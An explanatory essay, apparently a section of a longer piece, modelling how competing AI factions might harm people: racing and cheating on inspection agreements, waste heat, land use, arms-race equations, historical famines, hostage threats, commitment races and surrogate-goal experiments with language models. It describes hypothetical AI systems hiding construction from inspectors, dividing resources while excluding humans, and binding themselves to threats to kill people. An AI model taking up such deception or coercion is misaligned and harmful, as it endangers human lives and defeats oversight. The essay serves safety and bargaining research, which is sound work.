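When *r* is 1, A prefers to wait if B also waits. But if A expects B to race, A will race too, since waiting would leave it 17 worse off and save nobody. Both factions could care enough about people to hold back and still kill them because neither trusted the other.

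Inspection could help a great deal, because B would gain very little by cheating if A could see its building sites and start again as soon as B did. After one day of secret building, B's share would rise from 50 to about 51 per cent when *r* is 2, but B would then lose 20 because people would die in the race that followed. Under these assumptions, cheating benefits B only if it can hide the building for more than about 18 days. A large new power station would be hard to hide for that long, though a factory underground or far out in space might not be.

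An agreement is harder to keep with more factions, because a single faction that refuses to wait can make it fail. If five equal factions agreed to stop for a month and one broke the agreement without being noticed, its share would rise from 20 to 50 per cent at *r* = 2. Greenblatt similarly argues that even if most AI systems had no interest in growth, a few that wanted to expand quickly would do so unless the others stopped them or reached a deal.

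The factions might also make a deal that did nothing for people. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that several AI systems could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

### Heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculated how much growth the planet could take. The world now uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 20 terawatts (trillion watts). The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight, roughly 120,000 terawatts. Waste heat therefore adds very little to global warming today, but ten doublings of energy use would multiply it by about a thousand.

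The heat an object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat adds a fraction *f* to the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun, the Earth's average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin (15°C), has to rise by roughly 288 × ((1 + *f*)^¼ − 1) degrees for the extra heat to escape.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
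|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 640 | 0.5% | 0.4°C |
| 7 | 2,600 | 2% | 1.5°C |
| 10 | 20,000 | 17% | 11°C |
| 12 | 82,000 | 68% | 40°C |
| 14 | 330,000 | 270% | 110°C |

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It leaves out the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would trap more heat. It also gives the Earth's eventual temperature, which the oceans would delay by a year or more. Nachtrieb and Smith reach a similar result, with the surface at boiling point after about 14 doublings.

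People would die well before that. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that with 11 or 12 degrees of warming, most places where people now live would at times be too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself. Machines would also need more cooling, but they could keep working at outdoor temperatures that no person could survive. A faction would have some reason of its own to stop heating the planet, but that reason might come too late to save people.

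How soon this could happen depends on the rate of growth. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, found that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year. That agrees with the table, because energy use growing at 1 per cent a year doubles roughly every 70 years, so 14 doublings would take a little under 1,000 years. Ten doublings would take a decade at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month.

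Heating the Earth this much would require an energy source that does not exist yet. Ordinary nuclear reactors would run out of uranium long before ten doublings, judging by the resources that Nachtrieb and Smith list. They assume the energy would come from fusing deuterium from seawater, but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station.

### Land and climate

Solar panels avoid most of the heat problem because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway, but they need land. According to Do the Math, a blog by the physicist Tom Murphy, panels that are 20 per cent efficient and cover all the world's land would supply about 7,000 terawatts, 350 times what the world uses now. Energy use would reach that level after between eight and nine doublings. One doubling earlier, half the land would still be free, so people might not realise how little time they had left.

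A shortage of materials might stop the builders first. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder estimates that covering all land with his thin panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than five times the known reserves. But those reserves would still cover nearly a fifth of the land, which is more than the world's crops occupy. A faction could start with deserts, where few people live, but in a race it might prefer flat farmland close to its factories, because long power lines would use more metal and it would take longer to recover the energy spent on them.

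Fossil fuels are the quickest source of energy at first, because the mines, wells and power stations already exist. Christiano thought it much more likely that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that an AI system would kill people by enclosing the sun. Binder estimates that an automated economy that did not burn fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double in size.

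In a race, a permanently lower growth rate sets a system back far more than a single delay does. Suppose that A and B start equally strong, but A gives up fossil fuels and doubles its strength every two years, while B burns them and doubles every year. After four years, A's strength has grown fourfold and B's sixteenfold. A's share of the prize is then 20 per cent if *r* is 1 and 6 per cent if *r* is 2, and the gap keeps widening until B runs out of fuel.

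AI systems in a race might use up the world's fossil fuels quickly. The coal, oil and gas resources in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would last about 1,000 years at today's rate of energy use, but less than ten if energy use doubled every year and fossil fuels supplied all of it. Burning all of them would release roughly twenty times as much carbon dioxide as people have emitted since the industrial revolution. Much of the coal is too deep to mine cheaply, so a race would probably burn only part of it, but a small part would be enough to wreck the climate.

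A faction could avoid nearly all this damage by building in space, where there is more sunlight and nobody to harm. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay a lone winner by less than a year. At Binder's main estimate, a year is one doubling, so a faction that lost a year by taking this route alone would get 33, 20 or 6 per cent of the prize, as in the first example. If its rival doubled every month, the rival would be 4,096 times as strong by the end of the year. Providing shelters would set a faction back much less than keeping Earth habitable, so even a faction that cared about people might offer them only shelters.

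### Extinction without a war

The same kind of harm could come from ordinary business. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts hypothetical cases of human extinction by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. It does not present any of the cases as inevitable.

In their story of unintended extinction, robots take over almost all paid work from 2030. Some of them have legal rights, and they become the main buyers as well as the main producers. In more and more places, landowners earn more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from crops. Food supplies shrink, and factories release pollution that poisons people but not robots. Some people rebel, and the machines kill them. Most of the rest starve within a few years after farming ends.

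Human governments at war have also taken food and power from civilians to make weapons, but the owners of the robots in Critch and Tsimerman's story do not need people even as workers or soldiers. The famine is unplanned, but no one with enough money or power to prevent it wants to do so.

The story leaves out how little energy it would take to prevent the harm. The food that eight billion people eat supplies about one terawatt. Growing it indoors under lamps might take a hundred times as much, which is five times the world's current energy use. After world energy use had doubled ten times, that would be about half of one per cent of the total. An economy that large could easily feed everyone, provided they had been kept alive until then.

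Competition could still stop anyone from making even a small sacrifice to spare humans. Binder argues that if one American state restricted the robots, the industry would move to another state, and that if the United States gave them up, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. A government that reserved farmland for people might lose its factories in the same way. Farmland matters most during the economy's early doublings, when the economy is still too small to feed everyone by other means.

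## How military production displaces food, power and goods for people

An arms race can leave people short of food and fuel years before any fighting starts. Tanks use steel that could have made tractors, and weapons factories employ people who could have grown food. If each side arms because the other does, both can end up spending far more than they intended.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who served in a Quaker ambulance unit during the First World War, described this process with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as follows, where *x* and *y* are the arms of sides A and B at time *t*:

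d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which A's and B's arms grow.

| Coefficients | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *k*, *l* | Reaction | How strongly A responds to B's arms, and B to A's |
| *a*, *b* | Fatigue | How much the cost of its own arms holds each side back |
| *g*, *h* | Grievance | How fast each side would arm if neither had any arms yet |

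Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, linked fatigue to people's grumbling about the cost of rearmament. He allowed grievance to be negative, as it might be between friendly countries, and added terms for submissiveness because arms can frighten a rival as well as provoke it.

Suppose that A and B each start by spending 5 per cent of their output on arms (*x* and *y*), and that the grievance terms *g* and *h* are both 2. In the stable case, the reaction coefficients *k* and *l* are 0.3 and the fatigue coefficients *a* and *b* are 0.5. Spending rises towards 10 per cent and stops there, because a reaction of 3 plus a grievance of 2 equals a fatigue of 5. In the runaway case, the reaction coefficients are 0.5 and the fatigue coefficients are 0.3.

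| Years | Stable case | Runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 31% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 101% |

No country can spend more than it produces for long, so the race would have to end before the tenth year. Richardson thought that runaway growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy. By the time the race ended, civilians would have lost most of what they used to consume.

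With positive grievances, the arms race stabilizes if the product of the two sides' fatigue coefficients, *ab*, is greater than the product of their reaction coefficients, *kl*, and escalates without limit if it is smaller. An AI faction might have very low fatigue, since it would have no population to complain. If a human state with a fatigue of 0.5 faced a faction with a fatigue of 0.1, and both had a reaction coefficient of 0.3, *ab* would be 0.05 and *kl* 0.09. Both sides would then arm without limit, even though the state's citizens objected to the cost as much as before.

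More rivals also make a race harder to stop. Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone. In the stable case above, adding a third identical side would double the arms each side reacts to, raising the combined reaction to 0.6, which exceeds the fatigue of 0.5.

The evidence for the model is weak. Richardson tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the runaway case predicts. But pressure from arms makers inside each country could have produced the same growth. Smith reports that most surveys have found little statistical support for stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted them better than most countries' spending did until 1997, when the pattern seems to have broken down.

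*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay before each side reacts. The delay can make military spending rise and fall in cycles, which would give civilians some relief between peaks. The paper derives this result mathematically and does not test it on real countries. Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Whether AI systems would stop to think depends on their ability to bargain and keep their promises.

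### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union imposed hardship on its people to prepare for war long before Germany invaded in June 1941. According to *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime* (Harrison, 2008), recent research suggests that fear of war played a large part in Stalin's decision to force peasants into collective farms. The farms allowed the state to decide how much grain to take, and when it took too much, millions of people starved. Arms were still a small part of the economy at the time, and the state was also exporting grain to buy foreign machinery, so weapons production alone did not cause the famine. By 1940, however, rearmament had pushed consumption per person below its earlier peak.

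Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, estimates that the share of Soviet output going to defence rose from 17 per cent in 1940 to 61 per cent in 1942. Total output fell by 34 per cent over the same period, largely because Germany had occupied so much of the country. If output in 1940 was 100, the amount left for civilian uses fell from 83 to about 26. Foreign aid added about 3, which brought the total to roughly a third of its 1940 level. There were also fewer people to feed, because many now lived under German rule. Consumption per person in 1943 was probably about 60 per cent of the pre-war level.

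The Soviet state got food for soldiers and war workers mainly by requisition. In 1940 it took 38 per cent of the grain harvest and 43 per cent of the meat. In 1942, when total farm output was about 60 per cent lower, it took 47 per cent of the grain and 68 per cent of the meat. Peasants ate what was left. In the First World War, by contrast, peasants had been able to keep their food, and they sold less of it because factories had stopped making the goods they wanted to buy. The cities went hungry, which helped to bring down the Tsar in 1917.

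The army also took men, horses and tractors from the farms. By the end of the war four in five collective farmers were women, and they did most of the work by hand.

About half the population received official rations, which varied by job. Bread made up 80 to 90 per cent of the calories. Only a minority of essential workers could survive on their ration, so the others grew food or bought it at the collective farmers' markets, where prices in 1943 were about ten times the 1940 level. Weapons, meanwhile, had become about 40 per cent cheaper because factories were making so many of them.

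Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely behind Soviet lines in 1942, or over 700,000 in a year. Many were prisoners in labour camps or people trapped by the German siege of Leningrad. The towns of Siberia are better evidence of the war economy's own effect, since they were far from the fighting. Their death rate in 1942 was 29 per thousand, compared with 18 per thousand for the whole country in 1940. Even there, Germany's capture of farmland in the west caused part of the hunger. Death rates fell after 1942, but Harrison thinks this was because the weakest people had already died.

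### Bengal

Bengal, a province of British India, had a famine in 1943 although it was never a major battlefield. Japan had captured Rangoon in March 1942, ending rice imports from Burma. To keep supplies from a possible Japanese invasion, officials removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. According to Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010), this hurt fishermen and boatmen, who were already among the poorest, and made it more expensive to move food. In January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Bengal's chief minister to find more rice for Ceylon even if Bengal went short.

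Calcutta made more than half of India's war goods, so the authorities fed the city first. In *Poverty and famines*, Sen (1981) describes how employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. When the government bought rice for the city at market prices, it drove up prices in the countryside.

Sen measures what people can afford to eat by multiplying what they have to sell by its price, then dividing by the price of food. Wholesale rice in Calcutta cost 13 to 14 rupees a maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August, so a labourer who spent 14 rupees a month on rice could buy 82 pounds in December but only 31 in August. In parts of eastern Bengal the price reached 80 rupees. A sharecropper paid in part of the crop was safer than a labourer paid in cash, according to the London Review of Books' review of Sen's *Poverty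 and Famines*.

The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, but Sen found that the inquiry's own method gave around three million. Many victims died of diseases that spread during the famine.

Sen attributed the Bengal famine of 1943 to wartime inflation and speculation, which put food out of the reach of people whose wages had not kept up, rather than to a shortage of food. He calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. With wheat included, he found about 9 per cent more grain per person than in 1941.

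Critics reply that little rice was left over from the previous year and that officials had overestimated the harvest, which a cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged. In 2011 the historian Mark Tauger and the writer Madhusree Mukerjee challenged Sen's evidence in The New York Review. Sen answered that they had made too much of a typing error that did not affect his argument. Bowbrick (2026), in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi’s Paper*, rejects the idea that the dispute is mainly about words.

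Ó Gráda's evidence against large-scale hoarding is strong. In the summer of 1943 officials searched villages and then Calcutta for hidden rice and found almost no surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 concerned rice. Bengal's normal harvest was barely enough to feed its people, so even a modest shortfall was dangerous. But he also found that the fall in the harvest did not explain which districts had the most deaths. The harvest fell most in the west, while most victims were in the east, where food had become much more expensive. This supports Sen's point that total food supply does not determine who starves.

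Ó Gráda puts most of the blame for the Bengal famine on the British government's refusal to spare food and ships from the war. In July 1943 Leo Amery, the minister for India, asked the war cabinet for grain. It offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which would wait in Colombo for instructions. In September it refused to divert ships. Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that the starvation of Bengalis mattered less to the war than that of Greeks, but he thought Churchill was forgetting Britain's responsibility to its empire.

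Whichever account is correct, the famine did the most harm to the people least useful to the war. If Sen is right, a race between AI factions could starve people even if there were enough food for everyone, because others could pay more for it. If Ó Gráda is right, people could starve because no faction would spare the transport to bring them food.

### Data centres, electricity and memory chips

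AI companies already compete with households and other industries for electricity and computer chips, which shows how buyers with a lot of money can raise prices for everyone else. This is commercial competition between firms that people run, and it is very different from an arms race between AI systems.

The clearest case is PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 American states and in Washington, DC. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand is highest, sets the price by auction, and passes the cost on to customers.

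| Year starting in June | Auction price (dollars per megawatt per day) | Total cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 270 | 14.7 |
| 2026 | 329 | 16.1 |
| 2027 | 333 | 16.4 |

PJM's independent market monitor attributed 23.1 billion dollars, or 49 per cent, of the cost of the last three auctions to data centres, including some not yet built. New Jersey regulators said household electricity bills would rise by 17 to 20 per cent in June 2025, mainly because of the first of these large increases in auction prices.

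The auctions had other problems too. PJM had changed its rules so that many power stations were credited with less capacity, old stations were closing, and new ones waited years to connect to the grid. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that between 2019 and 2024, US states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have smaller price increases, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. The study also found that spending on local power lines, repairs after storms and wildfires, and the price of gas had affected electricity prices more than demand growth had. Its data end before the 2025 price increase reached customers. New demand can lower bills when the grid has spare capacity, but it can raise them when the grid does not.

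AI companies have also made memory chips more expensive. Their servers use high-bandwidth memory, which, according to the manufacturer Micron, takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. A factory that makes more of it therefore makes much less memory for phones and laptops. Reuters reported that Samsung raised the price of a 32-gigabyte module from 149 dollars in September 2025 to 239 dollars in November. In December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could supply larger customers.

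The research firm IDC forecast in February 2026 that smartphone unit sales would fall by about 13 per cent that year because of the memory shortage, and that phones costing less than 100 dollars might no longer be worth making. Poorer buyers would be the first to go without. AI demand was only one cause of the shortage. Manufacturers had also cut production after prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, they were phasing out older types of memory, and worried buyers were stockpiling.

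Higher electricity bills and more expensive phones are much less harmful than famine, and people can still do something about them. In January 2026 the White House and several state governors urged the grid operator PJM to make technology companies pay for new power stations. Households would have no such recourse against an AI faction that did not depend on their votes or money.

### What would protect people if machines did the work

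| Why governments have fed people | Example | If machines did the work |
|---|---|---|
| They needed workers | Rations in the Soviet Union and Calcutta | A faction would feed only the few people it still needed |
| They needed soldiers | The Red Army's priority for food | This reason would disappear |
| They needed taxes and loans | Soviet war taxes and bonds | This reason would survive only if people owned something that earned an income |
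| They needed consent | Hunger in Russian cities before the 1917 revolution | This reason would survive only while people could vote out or overthrow whoever controlled the machines |
| They felt some responsibility | Amery's argument for sending grain to Bengal | A faction might have slight care for humans |

Sen argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, because elections and a free press force leaders to act. Bengal had an elected assembly, but British officials held the real power and wartime censorship restricted the newspapers. A democratic government that handed its defences to an AI faction might keep its elections and still lose control of the food supply.

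People without wages would have to live on what they owned. Cash would protect them poorly, because if food prices rose tenfold, as they did in the Soviet markets, savings that could have bought ten years of food would buy only one. Land would be better, especially for owners who could grow food on it. But during the famine in Bengal, nearly a quarter of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land, and land prices rose far less than the price of rice. People who had to sell land to eat also lost its protection for the next year.

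Shares in the companies that own the machines might keep up with prices better, since those companies would be bidding for the land and electricity. In an arms race, though, a company might spend everything on expansion and pay no dividends. Shareholders would then have to sell shares to buy food, and many people own no shares. A legal right to a fixed amount of food and electricity would protect the poor better, because its value would not fall when prices rose. The food guarantees in Calcutta protected the workers they covered in this way.

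People's property claims depend on someone enforcing them. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that robots would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing or killing humans would weaken those laws. This gives AI systems a reason to respect human property even if they do not care about humans. That reason is strongest while AI factions settle their disputes in court, and would be much weaker once they were at war. The British and Soviet governments both seized private property when they thought war required it.

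## Threats that use humans as hostages

An AI faction that no longer needed human workers or respected human property could still gain by threatening people. If a rival cared about a city's inhabitants or depended on them, the faction could demand territory or computing power in return for leaving them alive.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory of such threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He distinguished brute force, which takes what an opponent has, from coercion, which makes the opponent hand it over. Coercion depends on what he called the *power to hurt*, which works best when held in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid pain that has not yet come. The coercer has to know what the victim values, and the victim has to believe that the harm will follow if it refuses and will not follow if it gives in.

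Military strategists make a similar calculation. According to Schaub (2009), a threat deters an adversary if it leads them to expect that defiance will be worse than compliance, even after allowing for the chance that the threat won't be carried out.

### A hostage game

Suppose an AI system, A, values the survival of a city's people at 30, and another system, B, threatens to kill them unless A hands over resources it values at 20. If A thinks B will carry out the threat with probability *q*, A's expected loss from refusing is 30*q*. A therefore hands over the resources only if *q* is above two thirds.

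In the earlier examples, A could count the human loss of 1,000 as 30 because it cares about people or because it needs them. A faction that gives human loss a weight of 0.03 would count it as 30, and so would a faction that cares nothing for people but has workers worth 30 to it. If A neither cared about the people nor needed them, B could get nothing by threatening them.

A must also believe that giving in will save the hostages. Suppose there is a chance *s* that they die even if A gives in, because B breaks its word or the war kills them anyway. A then gives in only if 30(*q* − *s*) is more than 20. Even if B is certain to carry out its threat, A will refuse if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the hostages will die even if it gives in.

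Suppose B would lose 5 in weapons and damage from retaliation by killing the people. Once A has refused, B gains nothing by killing them, so if B decides only then, it will not attack. A can foresee this and refuse. B can make its threat credible by binding itself in advance, for example with a program that will attack unless the payment arrives and that B cannot stop. If B can prove this to A, *q* becomes 1 and A pays.

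A can bind itself too, by adopting a rule never to pay.

| | A pays if the threat is certain | A never pays |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| B makes a binding threat | A −20, B +20 | A −30, B −5, and the people die |

If B knows A's rule, it can only lose by making a threat, so it leaves the people alone. But with these numbers, a threat is worth making whenever B thinks A is more than 20 per cent likely to pay. At 30 per cent, B gains 2.5 on average, even though the people die seven times out of ten.

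Kidnappings by humans provide some evidence on refusing to pay. The United States and Britain refuse to pay ransoms to terrorists, while several European governments have reportedly paid. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016) estimated that countries that made concessions suffered 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings afterwards. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman (2017) found no sign that refusal protected Americans from kidnapping. They also found that jihadist groups had freed about four in five of their European hostages but only one in four Americans. The two studies' findings conflict on whether refusal deters kidnappers, but the second study suggests that refusal is very dangerous for those already captured.

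A third faction, C, may also be watching. If C would make the same demand after seeing A give in, A would lose 40 in total by giving in, so it refuses even when it is certain that B would carry out the threat. B wants C to believe its future threats. Killing the hostages would lose B 5, but if B hopes to extract 20 from C later, it would still gain overall as long as the killing raised the chance of C giving in by more than 25 percentage points. C's presence therefore gives A more reason to refuse and B more reason to kill the hostages. C could protect them by promising to take at least 20 from any faction that profits from such a threat, but it would need the strength and a reason to do so.

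### Whether indifference would protect people

The game suggests that rivals have a reason to threaten people only if the faction they are targeting cares about people. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that if an AI system has learned what humans want and acts on it, a rival trying to extort something from it might threaten the worst violation of human wishes it can carry out, such as killing people. The AI systems that served people best would then attract the most threats against people.

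A's indifference protects people only from being used as hostages. If A could gain 10 by building over the city, an indifferent A would do it, and everyone would die. If A instead valued the people at 30, it would leave the city alone, and they would die only if B made a threat, A refused and B carried it out. If B had a 50 per cent chance of making the threat, A of refusing it and B of then carrying it out, the people would face a 12.5 per cent risk of death instead of a certainty.

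An AI system's concern for people can endanger them when it can neither harm nor protect them but a rival system can. The concern does nothing for these people except make them useful to the rival as hostages. They would be safer if the first system did not care about them, provided that the rival had no other reason to kill them.

The danger also depends on whether B cares about the people. If B, like A, values them at 30, it loses 35 by carrying out the threat, and it can expect to gain from making the threat only if it thinks the chance that A will give in is above 64 per cent. People are in most danger from threats when one faction cares about them and the other does not. A might try to hide its concern, but B could infer it from what A does, such as moving its servers away from cities. An AI system whose developers had publicly promised that it would protect people would find it very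 hard to hide its concern.

### Why factions might carry out their threats

Killing hostages leaves both factions worse off than a deal, so it happens only when something goes wrong. The simplest cause is that one side misjudges the other's resolve. Suppose B threatens to kill hostages unless A concedes. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B means it, too low for A to concede. B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A will concede, high enough to make the threat worthwhile. Both act sensibly on their beliefs, but A refuses, and if B has bound itself to carry out the threat, the hostages die.

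Commitments can also conflict. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to any believable threat unless it is worried about its reputation. Whoever commits first therefore has a great advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

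In the hostage game, A loses nothing if it adopts its rule first and B sees it, but loses 20 if B binds itself first and A sees that. Each therefore has a reason to commit quickly, and if both commit before either learns what the other has done, the hostages die. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a similar example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Because checking takes time, each discovers the other's demand too late.

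AI systems that hurry to make commitments do so before thinking them through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but with slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, and each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack. He accepts that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but thinks AI systems could make lasting commitments more easily by altering their own code. An AI system that did not expect to meet other powerful rivals would also care less about its reputation.

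Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and others have been more optimistic. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist this pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

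### Cities as hostages in the Cold War

Schelling compared the nuclear balance to the old custom of exchanging hostages, in which rulers handed over relatives to guarantee a promise. The United States and the Soviet Union could each kill the other's civilians at any time, even though no one had been handed over. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that being able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack.

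The two governments took steps to make this arrangement more stable. They put missiles on submarines that a surprise attack could not destroy, so neither could escape retaliation by striking first. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences, which left most of their own citizens exposed. A government that could protect its cities might have been more willing to start a war.

Historians disagree about how much the hostages mattered. In *The Long Peace* (1986), John Lewis Gaddis credited the peace to nuclear weapons, but also to spy satellites, the relative simplicity of a two-power world, and unwritten rules such as not intervening with force in each other's spheres of influence. The political scientist John Mueller argued that memories of the Second World War would have prevented a third one even without nuclear weapons.

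Nuclear deterrence came close to failing several times. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear warheads that they could have used against an invasion. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to get the torpedo ready, and a colleague, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other Soviet veterans questioned parts of this account. President Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and one in two.

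Khrushchev and Kennedy both backed down from positions they had taken in public. Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. If either had bound himself with a program that nobody could stop, the deal might have come too late.

False alarms were a separate danger. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States would not start a war with so few and told his superiors that it was a mistake. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records to show that accidents and false warnings had been more common and more dangerous than most people thought. An AI faction with automatic retaliation would have no one in Petrov's position to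 question a warning, though it might also make fewer mistakes.

Nuclear deterrence is weaker evidence about threats against people who belong to neither side, because each superpower was protecting its own citizens. When the United States promised to defend Western Europe, Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and France built its own bomb. An AI faction that cared only slightly about humans would have even more trouble persuading a rival that it would fight for them.

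### Surrogate goals

If people cannot prevent threats altogether, they might at least make the failures harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann called it a *surrogate goal* in a blog post the following year. The idea is to give an AI system a second thing to protect, so that rivals threaten that instead of people. In the hostage game it would work like this:

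1. A's designers choose an event that hurts nobody and costs B as much as killing the people would. B could, for instance, destroy computer chips of its own worth 5.
2. They make A treat that event as a loss of 30, the same as the deaths, whenever B uses it as a threat.
3. They let B inspect A, so that B can confirm the change.
4. B threatens to destroy its chips unless A hands over 20. The threat is as likely to work as the old one and costs B the same if it fails.

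If A gives in, it loses 20, as before. If A refuses and B carries out its threat, B loses its chips and the people live. B has no reason yet to prefer the new threat to the old one, so A's designers would have to make A slightly more willing to give in to the new threat.

A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, since A still gives in just as often. A could refuse to give in, but Baumann warns that threateners would lose by this and might punish A to discourage others from doing the same. If A had no surrogate goal to draw the punishment away, they would aim it at the people. He therefore recommends that A adopt the surrogate goal before it starts refusing.

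Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) carried out the first experiments in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the second version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model had to give in or refuse, and the aim was to make it give in to both versions equally often.

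Simply explaining the idea to the model worked badly. Training it on examples worked best, and a three-step method came close. This method detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version with no mention of surrogate goals. It had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by no more than about 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained model.

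These results show that a model can learn the behaviour, but the experiment used models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation and let them answer only yes or no. Even the strong models often gave in to pointless threats until Oesterheld and colleagues told them not to. No threatener chose its own target, so the experiment did not test whether a rival would switch from threatening people to threatening money.

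A rival might not switch for several reasons. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that B may know things about its own costs that A does not. Suppose replacing the chips would really cost B 8, while killing the people would still cost it 5. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will pay, the threat against the people is worth 7.5 to it and the threat against the chips only 6. B would switch only if A let it demand more than 23 for the chips. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), Baumann includes B's reputation and the reactions of third parties among these hidden costs.

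B also has to believe that A cares about the chips. People and machines usually reveal what they value by putting effort into it, but a good surrogate goal should not distract A from its real goals. Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems could make their goals open to inspection. A would also have a reason to drop the surrogate goal later, since it would then no longer have to give things up to protect something worthless. B would have to be sure that A could not do this.

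Human hostages pose a special difficulty because several factions may care about the same people. If factions A and C both do, B can pressure both with one threat. If A and C have adopted unrelated surrogate goals, meant to draw threats away from what they originally value, B needs two separate threats and might find it easier to threaten the people after all. Baumann suggests that factions with similar goals should choose similar surrogates, but he sees no obvious way for them to agree on which.

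### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they can adopt it without agreeing on who would have won or what would be fair.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or yield, and each can send an army or only its leader. A country that sends an army can overrun one that sends only its leader, so both send armies. This table shows what each outcome is worth to the two countries, with the first country's value first.

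| | Second country demands | Second country yields |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| First country yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts. Nobody knows what the commissions will choose, so war is possible. The parliaments can remove that risk by giving their commissions two instructions. The first is to leave the armies at home if the other country does the same. The second is to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were worth −3 to each country, though it is really worth 1. The commissions then face the same choice as in the table, so they should choose as they would have before. Whenever they would have gone to war, the result is now a harmless clash.

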